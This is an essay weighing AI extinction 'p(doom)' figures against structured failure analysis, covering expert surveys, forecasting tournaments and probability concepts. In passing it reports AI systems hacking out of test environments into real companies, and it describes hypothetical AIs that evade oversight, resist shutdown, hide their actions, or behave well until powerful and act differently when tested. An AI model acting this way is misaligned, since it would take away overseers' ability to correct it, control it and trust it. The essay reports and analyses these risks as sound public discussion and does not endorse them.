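# Is AI Extinction Talk Mostly Entertainment? How to Tell Failure Analysis from p(doom) Rhetoric

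## The dispute and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who discuss it often sum up their view with a p(doom), the percentage probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe. Some critics regard these percentages, and the debates and stories around them, as entertainment made to look scientific. Others think researchers can study the danger as methodically as engineers study the failure of a reactor or a spacecraft. The dispute is some years old but reached a mass audience only in September 2026.

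On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on the social network X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI from July 2023 and at Anthropic only from July 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence,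 meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising once AI systems build their own successors. Several accounts left out this qualification, though Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quoted it in full.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the thread's views at over 110 million, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), put them at 169 million by 13 September. The safety researcher Jan Leike made a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views.

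The deadline attached to Hubinger's figure started to change almost as soon as the figure spread. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030, while Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, warned readers against this kind of number but then gave Hubinger's as the chance of destruction by 2030. paddo wrote "this decade". This error shortens a ten-year forecast to little more than four years. It also makes the claim stronger, because a catastrophe by 2030 can't be more likely than one by 2036.

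### Where the term came from, and what "doom" covers

The earliest known use of p(doom) seems to be a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to state their beliefs as probabilities. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Journalists began asking prominent people for their number, and AI researchers answered a version of the question in a survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Then interest faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, appeared in March 2026, less than six months before Coxon's thread.

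"Doom" has never had a settled meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. "Existential risk" usually covers more than extinction. It includes a collapse from which a few survivors could never rebuild, and a future in which people live on but permanently have no say over what happens to them. It doesn't include disasters from which humanity recovers, even very large ones. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of everyone alive, which is enough for some forecasters to call it a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because humanity recovered.

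The distinction matters even when comparing one person's numbers. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, noted that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The gap between that figure and his later "more than 10%" need not mean that he became much less confident or was careless. The older figure, as Wright gives it, has no ten-year limit and includes outcomes that some humans survive, while "more than 10%" is a minimum rather than an estimate.

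### What "mostly entertainment" could mean

Someone who dismisses talk of AI extinction as mostly entertainment may be claiming that people consume it as entertainment, that its arguments are poor, or that it is safe to ignore. It is easy to shift between these claims, but each needs its own kind of evidence, and each could be true while the others were false.

To know whether people consume extinction talk as entertainment, we would need evidence of what they watch and share, why they do it and whether they act differently afterwards. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) argues that it is entertainment, based on how people ordinarily use predictions. He observes that most forecasts are small talk or bids for attention, "a kind of cognitive snack food". That rings true as an observation about habits, but it doesn't measure why people watch or share extinction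 talk. View counts don't either, because a person who opened Coxon's thread in dread and a person who opened it for the thrill each add one view.

A warning's reach also doesn't show whether it is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the thread's spread partly to public anger at data centres, which had prepared an audience, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. Cascades spread true warnings as readily as false ones, and people can find real dangers exciting, as they do when they watch hurricane footage.

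Part of the dispute is whether talk of extinction is marketing. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a technology that might end the world sounds valuable. The computer scientist Cal Newport had already accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling" in a New York Times article that June. But Coxon pointed out in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That is decent evidence that he wasn't talking up his own holdings, but it doesn't change the companies' interests, and sincere people often make bad forecasts. The most sensible view seems to be Serazio's (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that a warning can be alarmist and work as advertising, intentionally or not, while the risk behind it is real.

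El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the case made in two well-known publications as a chain (AI rapidly improves itself, it becomes superintelligent, its aims turn out lethally wrong) and examines each link. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including claims that tie the danger to machines becoming conscious. Many people who worry about AI don't rely on that argument, so its weakness doesn't count against theirs. The review is evidence of a weak literature, but its search dates from September 2024 and covered only journals and proceedings in two academic databases. The reviewers note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate.

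Whether the danger is safe to ignore depends on facts about AI and the defences against it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios, concludes that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. This finding is reassuring about the present, but it doesn't contradict Hubinger, who also rated current models a low risk and was forecasting ten years ahead.

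The size of the loss also matters. Risk assessors commonly multiply a loss by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as much as the certain death of eight million. A low probability of extinction is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it. But the result is only as reliable as the probability, so it can't be trusted if the probability is made up.

### The two main positions

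Critics of p(doom) think the numbers do harm because they look like measurements. Harford calls the practice a "ritual exchange" of estimates and doubts that it is a good way to begin a serious conversation. Wright objects that nobody, inside the AI companies or outside them, has a formula for the odds, so a percentage only makes a hunch look precise. Hinton told CNN that his own estimate of 10% to 20% was a gut feeling. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that if cardiologists looked at the same scans and gave chances of heart failure from 0.1% to 99%, nobody would conclude that they were merely facing a hard case. The science writer Philip Ball treats the numbers as a side issue. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he objects that the AI industry has set the terms of the whole discussion and that reporters assume the people who build the technology must know best.

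Few of these critics think the risk is zero. Harford lists preventing AI from killing everyone among the conversations worth having, but he objects to opening with a p(doom) number.

People on the other side hold that a catastrophe can be analysed before it has ever happened. An engineer who wants to know how a new reactor might melt down works out which pumps, valves and operators would have to fail, and in what order, and looks for evidence on each, rather than asking colleagues for their gut feeling about meltdowns in general. Applied to AI, this approach may produce a percentage, but the percentage is its least useful part. The talk *Will AI end everything?* arrives at a number, but its author describes it mainly as a guide to the reasoning that goes into such a number. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, answered Coxon's thread with five numbered points and no percentage.

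Someone can hold this second view and still find the public debate dreadful. Much of the disagreement is about whether any method for assessing an event with no precedent is better than a hunch. Three concepts are central to that argument.

### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Take a traveller with a connecting flight. Suppose that one first flight in ten lands an hour late, that 60% of passengers on those late flights miss their connection, and that everyone who lands on time catches it. Writing the bar as "given", the calculation is:

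P(miss) = P(late) × P(miss | late) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The chance of missing the connection is 60% if the flight lands late and 6% overall. Both figures are correct, but a traveller who confuses them will worry too much when booking or too little after a late landing.

People quote p(doom) figures without saying which probability they mean. Isaac King's 2024 post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some possible meanings: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that everyone dies soon after somebody builds superintelligence, with no view on whether anybody will. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of the last kind, 50% if superintelligence is created. That is five times Hubinger's 10%, but comparing the two requires an estimate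 of how likely superintelligence is. Someone who shared Irving's 50%, expected any catastrophe to follow quickly, and thought superintelligence 20% likely within ten years would put the risk from superintelligence at 10% for the decade. If they thought it 80% likely, the risk would be 40%.

Bareis and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "foreshortening of the conditional" to describe how a hypothetical comes to be treated as fact. A writer begins with "if AI became able to improve itself without limit" and a few pages later is discussing what to do about it, as though the "if" had been shown to be true.

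### Reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens, and the base rate is how often it happened in that set. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old driver can't know what accidents she will have, so it looks at other drivers. It could use all drivers, all 19-year-olds, or only 19-year-olds in her city with her model of car, and each choice gives a different base rate. The narrower groups resemble her more closely but contain fewer cases, which makes their rates less reliable.

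The problem is worse for AI extinction, because the event has never happened and the candidate classes give very different rates. If AI is classed as one more new technology, the base rate of human extinction is zero. The rate is higher if AI is classed as the arrival of a more capable species, because less capable species have often fared badly after such arrivals. We can't settle from data which class is right, so forecasters have to argue that AI resembles one more than the other. Cardiologists have thousands of earlier patients to compare with, so a huge spread among their estimates would point to incompetence, whereas among AI forecasters it may only reflect the lack of any such record. That is still little reason to trust any one forecaster's figure.

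Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison explains why Hubinger's number shook the public so much. People heard it the way passengers hear airline safety figures, which rest on millions of flights. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But the comparison also counts against the laboratories, because an airline would not be allowed to fly a new aircraft if it couldn't estimate the danger.

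### Threat model

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which route, and what would have to fail for it to happen. A family worried about theft might picture a burglar breaking the back window while they are on holiday, or a former lodger using a key they
 kept. The family could lose the same things either way, but they would need a stronger window to stop the burglar and a new front-door lock to stop the lodger. An estimate that they have a 10% chance of being robbed would not help them choose between these fixes.

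Axios separates two broad routes to an AI catastrophe. In one, people use powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Barriers to this include the model's refusal to help, the difficulty of getting materials and the public-health response. In the other, people lose control of the AI itself, and the barriers are monitoring its behaviour, limiting what it can reach and being able to switch it off. A single p(doom) figure may combine both routes in any proportion.

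Hubinger's reply contained the beginnings of a threat model, since he said he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improvement rather than about present models. Marks wrote that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no robust method for doing so, and that their plan, so far as they have one, is to rely on each generation of AI to help align the next. He also pointed to AI systems from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, which outsiders can investigate. His account gives readers far more to examine than "more than 10%", but it omits the longest part of the explanation, which is how an AI system would get from breaking into a company's computers to killing everyone, and which barriers would have to fail in between.

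## What goes into a p(doom) figure

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Axios still reports his figure in those words. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Axios for the figure but presents it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The quote doesn't mention extinction or a date, and many very bad outcomes would leave people alive.

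The institute runs forecasting studies, so it has more practice with definitions than most newsrooms. Its post contrasts Amodei's 25% with an expert panel's 0.3% by 2030 as a sign that forecasts of AI catastrophe "vary wildly". But the panel was asked about AI killing a tenth of humanity by that date. The gap comes partly from disagreement and partly from comparing answers to different questions.

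A p(doom) figure depends on which outcome counts, by what date, and on what assumptions about AI. A survey figure also depends on how researchers word the question and combine the answers. Readers seldom see these choices. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarized Hubinger's view as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but the headline omitted that condition. Hubinger's own sentence also lacked the condition, and it put the chance at more than 10%. If safeguards help at all, the risk without them must be higher than the overall risk, so the two versions can't both be his estimate.

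### The outcome and the date

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a good idea of how much a forecast depends on the outcome and date chosen, because the same people forecast several combinations. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions) and 89 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war. They forecast first in private and then in teams, and could win cash for explanations that their teammates found useful. "Extinction" included any outcome in which AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. "Catastrophe" meant that AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts, which are the middle answers when all the answers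 are ranked by size.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A journalist could truthfully quote the AI experts' risk estimate as 12% or as 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. A reader who carelessly compared the superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe by 2100 with the experts' 1.1% for extinction by 2050 could even conclude that the superforecasters were more worried.

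Even the people who ran the tournament can mix up its numbers. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled at one point that AI experts had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters had put it at 1%. The final medians for AI were 3% and 0.38%. The 6% and 1% match the medians for extinction from any cause in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

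The AI experts' rows are based on about 30 people, who were not randomly chosen. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI extinction as a leading concern. One reader of the announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange-sounding ideas. The superforecasters were also self-selected, and they earned their record on very different kinds of questions.

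### Assumptions about AI

The forecasters disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any practical way to kill everyone. Doubters argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend the effort hunting them down. Others listed bioweapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might only need to succeed once. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion.

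After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. The median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The assumption about AGI may not explain the whole increase, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar gives it, asked for the probability of human extinction without requiring AI to be the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause had already been 1%.

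*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about what separates the optimists from the pessimists. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw future AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw it as an agent that might resist control, and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation on their own.

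Someone in the first cluster will arrive at a tiny p(doom), because they think AI doesn't want anything and has an off switch, which leaves hardly any way to lose control of it. Someone in the second will consider many more ways. If you ask both for a percentage, you learn how far apart they are but not that they disagree about the off switch, which would be far more useful to argue about.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety research. In his sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival. Field takes this pattern as a sign that unfamiliarity contributes to scepticism. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger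 plausible are the ones who read about it. Only one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. His clusters are therefore better evidence of which beliefs tend to occur together than of how many experts hold them.

People can also agree about the danger and disagree about when it comes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 experts and generalists chosen for being worried or sceptical about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For the next thousand years, however, the groups gave 40% and 30%, according to Karger. The thousand-year question covered a broader set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a large drop in wellbeing,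 so the longer horizon doesn't fully explain the agreement. Still, many of these sceptics evidently did not believe that AI was safe.

### Percentages, odds and wording

In the tournament's survey of the general public, estimates changed drastically when the question was asked differently. The institute first asked several hundred people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then asked the same people again, this time showing them the odds of some unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000) or a newborn baby becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million), and having them answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, although they had been given no new information about AI.

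The 1 in 30 million figure is not necessarily closer to what people believe than the 2% figure. When the researchers removed the most unlikely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so the list influenced their answers. Asking for a percentage probably influences answers too, pushing them towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. The researchers also added the examples and asked for odds at the same time, so it is hard to know which change mattered more. Karger thought that some respondents might only have meant that the risk was very low.

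When he gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees guessed that the format would affect them less, because the experts had mostly thought about the subject already and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If the format lowered the AI experts' estimate by a factor of 100 rather than 600,000, it would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

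Karger mentions Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at around 15%. A listener who heard only the number would have taken her for a pessimist. Readers can also misjudge odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people sometimes think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the bigger number, and recommends giving a risk in more than one format.

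Wording also affects specialists' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI specialists for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. Both versions describe the same probability curve, yet the answers differed on every question. The survey team averaged the two versions.

Survey organisers can also misdescribe their own question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in an early report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The report presented one statistic as the probability that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone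 who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected 30% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 30%. The institute revised the report, and a note under its *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

### Many answers, one headline

In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 respondents. The often-quoted mean of 14.4% comes from a version of the question with a 100-year limit.

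Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that the headlines were all variations on researchers thinking there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out that the question also covered permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who thought extinction 1% likely and permanent disempowerment 9% likely would have had to answer 10%. They also left out the disagreement among researchers. The 5% was a median, which means that half the answers were at or below 5% and half at or above it, so it may not be a number that many researchers believe.

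The 5% median and the 16.2% mean differ because a few very high estimates can raise a mean while barely affecting the median. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%, although nobody gave an estimate close to that mean. Both averages are valid, but the mean gives more weight to people who are extremely worried, which could be sensible if they know something the others don't.

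Grace's team surveyed 1,580 more researchers in 2024 and published the results in 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that most were academics without a company affiliation, and that over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He uses the result to argue against the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. It is good evidence for that argument, but weaker evidence that researchers have become more worried. In the 2023 survey, Grace's team asked the question in several forms. The share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). "Over half" in 2024 might therefore reflect a real change or only a different form of the question.

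Who is asked can matter more than any of this. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are more likely than most to be worried about AI risk. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the original was asked.

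### Why one panel gives 0.3% and another at least 10%

Two expert studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other, with estimates for 2030 that differ by a factor of more than 30. In the ninth round of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, the median expert gave about a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 for 18 of 24 separate AI risks.

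| | LEAP | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as catastrophic | More than 10% of the world's population dies within five years | For example, over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm |
| What each figure covers | All AI-caused catastrophes together | One of 24 risks |
| Assumption | None for the 0.3% | Nobody adds new measures against AI risks |
| Average | Median | Mean |

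A tenth of the world's population is now more than 800 million people, so LEAP's threshold for deaths is over 800 times MIT's. MIT also counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills no one but causes $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. Five years of losses at that level would total well over $100 billion, although AI would cause only part of that and some of MIT's experts may have been thinking of a single disaster. Those experts list false information among the five most severe risks, which suggests they weren't thinking mainly about mass death.

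LEAP itself offers a way to estimate how much the threshold matters. Its organisers also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for 2031:

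0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

The same panel, answering in the same weeks, gave about 16% or 0.3% for almost the same date, depending on how bad the event has to be. Those figures differ by a factor of about 50, more than the LEAP and MIT figures do. The smaller event has a far lower death threshold than MIT's catastrophe but the same damage threshold, and MIT's experts could also count intangible harm.

Comparing a mean with a median probably explains a smaller part of the gap. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was about three times the median. If the MIT answers were equally skewed, a mean of 10% would imply a median of about 3%, which is still ten times LEAP's 0.3%.

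MIT's assumption that nobody adds new safeguards raises its figures only a little. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective measures instead, every one of the 24 risks still carried more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%. LEAP's figure stays small even if AI advances quickly. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert gave 1% for that year, compared with 0.08% under slow progress. MIT also rated each risk separately, and combining them could only widen the gap with LEAP, since the chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of the likeliest one.

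Nobody has put both questions to both panels, so the panels may still disagree. But the definitions alone could produce a gap this large, so the gap isn't good evidence that MIT's experts are 30 times more worried about mass death. MIT argues that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That may well be right for a $100 billion disaster, but the 10% figure isn't an estimate of p(doom).

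### Whether anything supports the numbers

Careful wording can't give forecasters knowledge they don't have. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that p(doom) figures have no adequate basis. AI extinction has no close reference class, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past cases. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI would behave or how societies would respond. That leaves expert judgement, but in a passage Shendruk quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

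Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates. They favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought their essay had many good parts but quietly treated "unknowable" as "very low", when an unknown probability could also be high. He asked why a policy should have to be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but not have to be adequate if the risk is high. He also complained that they discussed biases that might push estimates up but not those that might push them down, and that they dismissed the possibility of arguing directly about how AI would behave.

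Byrnes is right about the asymmetry. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs more than a hunch to justify restricting what people may build. That is a reasonable view about who should bear the burden of proof, but it has no bearing on the size of the danger. Byrnes's last complaint also matters, because experts may know no more than anyone else about the overall chance of extinction while knowing a great deal about particular steps towards it, such as whether a model can detect that it is being tested. But his reply doesn't justify the percentages, since if the probability is unknowable, a confident 50% is as unfounded as a confident 0.01%.

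### What a personal probability can still express

A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something. A person who sincerely puts an event at 10% expects it about as much as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Some thinkers, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that unique events can have probabilities. Others reply, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain, that every event is unique in some way, and whether we treat it as unique depends on which cases we group it with. Either way, the red-ball comparison describes the speaker's state of mind, and can be accurate even if the belief is badly founded.

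There is some evidence that fine distinctions between probabilities carry information. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman says that forecasters in a study he co-wrote for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum could consistently tell different probabilities apart, and that they gained most from precision when the chances were very small. Researchers could score those forecasts against what happened, but they have no such record for extinction.

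Stated probabilities can also be checked for consistency. Someone who gives a higher chance to extinction by 2030 than to extinction by 2050 has made a mistake, whatever the facts about AI. So has someone whose p(doom) is lower than the figure implied by their own estimates of how likely superintelligence is and how likely it is to cause extinction. Words like "serious risk" are too vague to reveal either error. Consistency is a weak test, though, because two people can both be consistent and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of hundreds.

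Karger gives a more practical reason for collecting the numbers. He argues that people who attend congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but seldom state their starting point. With published estimates, a reader can say that they are much less worried than the forecasters and explain why. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the substantial probabilities given by knowledgeable people are a reason to take the danger seriously. Those probabilities are a reason to look into it, but the same list of estimates runs from below 0.01% to 99.9%, so how much further they should persuade anyone depends on the arguments behind them.

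Giving a range is usually more honest than giving a single number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts disagreeing with each other and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median alone hides both. "Between 1% and 10% that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, mostly through engineered pandemics" is longer than "my p(doom) is 5%", but it is specific enough to dispute, for example by arguing that vaccines would arrive in time.

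## Whether an extinction forecast can be checked

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. One wet or dry day proves little, so anyone who wants to know how good a forecaster is has to score many forecasts together. A common measure is the Brier score, which counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

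If it rains, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it stays dry it scores 0.49. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, forecasters get their best average score by giving the probability they believe. Calibration is a separate test of whether events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

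Both tests need outcomes, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be alive to record it. As long as anyone is left to score the forecasts, the outcome is "no extinction", so the best score goes to whoever gave the lowest probability, even if they said 0% without thinking about it.

Waiting until 2100 doesn't help much either. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If humanity reaches 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%. The ratio of these two numbers, called a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. Here it is 1.03, which is almost no evidence for either forecast over the other.

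### Smaller disasters

Researchers therefore look for something they can score sooner. One candidate is a precursor, a smaller failure or near miss that shares steps with a larger disaster. Suppose two forecasters give 25% and 80% to a major AI harm event by 2031. If none occurs, the first had given that outcome 75% and the second 20%:

0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75

If no event occurs, someone who started with even odds on which of them to trust should favour the first by 3.75 to 1, or about 79 to 21. If an event does occur, they should favour the second by 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2 to 1, or about 76 to 24. Neither result would settle the matter, but either would be evidence, and it would be available in about five years.

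The LEAP panel's question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is a precursor question of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both saw an even chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Applying the same one-in-four chance for 2031 gives superforecasters about 18%, close to the experts' 16%, so the outcome by then will barely favour either group. Yet superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament differed eightfold on extinction. A higher forecast for the smaller event also doesn't necessarily mean a higher one for extinction. The public gave the lowest figure for the smaller event, but when asked for a percentage in 2022, it had given extinction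 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure.

The forecasters' reasons help explain this. They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. If a faulty AI system cut the power to several hospitals and 60 patients died, the answer to LEAP's question would be yes. The accident would show that people had relied on AI carelessly, but it would provide very little evidence about whether an AI system could resist being shut down. Someone whose p(doom) depends on that should hardly change it.

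Precursors are also a poor guide if the catastrophe would come without any. Some people fear an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so they expect years without incident whether or not the danger is real. Critics can fairly object that this makes the fear hard to test. Those who hold it could still make predictions about other evidence, such as whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

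A small disaster might make a large one less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The odds of 79 to 21 therefore concern which forecaster understands smaller harms. Those odds apply to extinction only if the two forecasters disagree about both for the same reason, which they should state beforehand.

Somebody also has to decide whether AI caused the harm. The forecasting question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, requires that the incident wouldn't have happened without AI, and excludes ordinary software bugs. The 60 hospital deaths would come to only $600 million, so the same accident could count for LEAP but not for this question. These rules can be applied, but MIT's experts were also asked to consider the collapse of privacy or democratic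 norms, and it is hard to imagine a scoring rule for those that both sides would accept.

### Forecasts with a condition

Forecasters can also make their long-range estimates depend on nearer events that people can check. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 5% if it is rapid. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario came closer, and the experts should then move towards the figure they gave for it. Checking whether they do would test their consistency, but not the accuracy of the estimates.

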